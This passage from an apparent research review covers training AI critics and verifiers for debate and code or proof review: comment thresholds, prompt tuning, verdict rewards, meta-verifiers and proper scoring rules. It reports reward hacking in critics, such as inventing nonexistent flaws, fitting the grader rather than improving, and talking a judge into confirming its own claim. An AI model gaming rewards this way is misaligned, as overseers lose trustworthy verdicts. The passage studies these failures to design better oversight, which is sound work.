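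Trębacz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to single comments. They want the reviewer to make comments that maximise

*P*(correct) × *S* − *V* − *P*(incorrect) × *F*,

where *S* is the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking the comment, and *F* is the harm from a false alarm. It follows that a comment is worth making only if its chance of being correct exceeds (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). With a saving of 10, a checking cost of 1 and a false-alarm cost of 2, that threshold is 25%. If the bug is serious enough to make the saving 50, the threshold drops to about 6%. If the saving is only 1, the comment isn't worth making even when the reviewer is certain, which is often the case for a typing error in a personal notebook.

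OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in the reviewer it released, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, and they accept oversensitivity. They warn against using one reviewer for both purposes, partly because a model trained to satisfy an oversensitive reviewer may start writing overcautious code. In debate, a critic that gets nearly every answer rejected also leaves the proposer with little to learn from.

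### Adjusting the critic with instructions

The easiest way to adjust a critic's strength is to change its prompt. Trębacz and colleagues adjusted their reviewer's trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms by varying its instructions from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

Researchers have also used prompts to set how readily models agree in multi-agent debate. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that such debates worked best with a modest amount of opposition. Smit and colleagues reported in 2024 that adjusting the level of agreement could improve a debate method enough to beat all the non-debate methods they tried. Yao and colleagues later used an eight-level scale, and its best settings were only slightly better than no instruction. All three studies measured final-answer accuracy, so they don't show how a given instruction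 changes a critic's detection and false-alarm rates, which the planted-flaw test can measure directly.

Instructions are less dependable once training begins. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics with different prompts ended up behaving alike because they had the same reward. A developer who trains the critic therefore has to adjust the reward as well as the instructions.

### Training critics on known answers

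Outside debate, several groups have trained critics with reinforcement learning on tasks with known answers. They found that a critic needs a direct reward for judging answers correctly, in addition to any reward for useful advice.

Xi and colleagues give the clearest figures. They trained a critic in two stages, rewarding correct verdicts in the first and successful revisions in the second. The second stage also kept a smaller reward for correct verdicts and penalised the critic for drifting far from its first-stage behaviour. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems.

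| Critic's training | Critic's verdicts that were right | Revised answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | | 45.7% |
| Imitation of example critiques | 67.6% | 51.8% |
| Reward for correct revisions only | 71.4% | 53.9% |
| Both stages | 85.2% | 58.4% |

With a smaller model, removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered the critic's verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%. Training a critic to give useful advice can therefore make it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both correct judgments and useful revisions, and reports that imitation alone did not make critiques thorough enough.

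In these studies the model being criticised was cooperative, and nobody trained it to get errors past the critic. The results show that training can make a critic a better classifier, but not that the improvement would hold against an opponent or that the critic could lead a judge to the right verdict. The critic in the DeepMind experiments was slow to learn how to lead a judge to the right verdict.

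### Making false objections costly

A reward for correct verdicts still allows a critic to invent flaws. If an answer is wrong, the critic earns the full reward for rejecting it, even if the error it describes doesn't exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, identified this loophole while training a model to check mathematical proofs. The checker listed the problems in a proof and gave it a score *s*′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close this was to an expert's score *s*:

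*R*(score) = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

To close the loophole, the researchers had experts grade a sample of the checker's reports, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to do the same. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score supported by invented flaws could receive no reward.

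The average quality of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality measure, so part of the gain may come from the checker fitting the meta-verifier's scoring rather than writing better reports. A later stage provides better evidence, because there the researchers replaced human labelling entirely with many checks and meta-checks of each proof, and they report that the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgments.

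Shao and colleagues found that, at least for proofs, checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one and takes models fewer examples to learn. This gives some support to penalising spurious critiques in debate training. But their meta-verifier had no stake in the result, whereas the proposer in a debate would, and the debate version is still only a proposal.

Penalizing false objections requires a precise definition of them. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives one in the instructions for a model that rewards proof checkers. The model compares each reported error with the errors experts have marked and counts unmatched claims as false positives, except for problems reported after the first fatal error in a proof. Without such an exception, a critic could lose reward for objecting to steps that rest on a mistake it had already found.

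Simultaneous closing statements, the other fix suggested for debate training, are at least practical. Debaters spoke simultaneously in both *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and the study by Elasky and colleagues, but neither study tested this as a fix for the back-stab.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A critic that can only object or stay silent hides how sure it is. It could instead report a probability *q* that the answer is flawed, and earn a reward based on a *proper scoring rule*, a formula from forecasting that pays most, on average, for an honest report. One such rule is the quadratic, or Brier, score:

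reward = 1 − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is flawed and 0 if it is sound. If the critic believes that the chance of a flaw is *p*, its expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². The slope of this expression as *q* changes is 2(*p* − *q*), so the reward is highest when *q* equals *p*.

A simpler reward, 1 − |*q* − *y*|, has a different effect. The table shows a critic's expected reward under each rule if it assigns a 30% probability to there being a flaw.

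| Reported chance of a flaw | Quadratic reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the linear rule, a critic that thinks there is a 30% chance of a flaw gets the highest expected reward by reporting 0%. *ProCrit* (2026) uses a linear reward to improve the scores of a critic trained for sarcasm detection. This reward should teach the critic which side of 50% an answer falls on, but it also encourages exaggerated confidence. Shao and colleagues' score reward is linear too, though their checker chooses one of three grades instead of reporting a probability.

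*ExecuCritic* (2026) handles unreliable scores by changing how much influence they have. It trains a model to write programs, using both software tests and a critic's scores. For several programs written for the same task, the training signal for program *i* is

*A*ᵢ + α ρ *S*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is its standardised test result, *S*ᵢ is the critic's standardised score, α is a fixed weight, and ρ is the rank correlation between the test results and the critic's scores. A critic that ranks the programs as the tests do has its full influence. One whose ranking is unrelated to the tests has none, and one that ranks them backwards has its scores reversed. This limits the damage from a bad critic, but only on tasks that have tests.

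Using a scoring rule also requires knowing whether the answer was really flawed. If the judge's verdict is treated as the truth, a critic can report a 99% chance of a flaw and then persuade the judge that there is one. A developer could avoid this by including answers with planted flaws and answers known to be sound in the critic's training, and applying the scoring rule only to those. This would work only if the critic couldn't tell that the flaws were planted. When McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones, small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with size.
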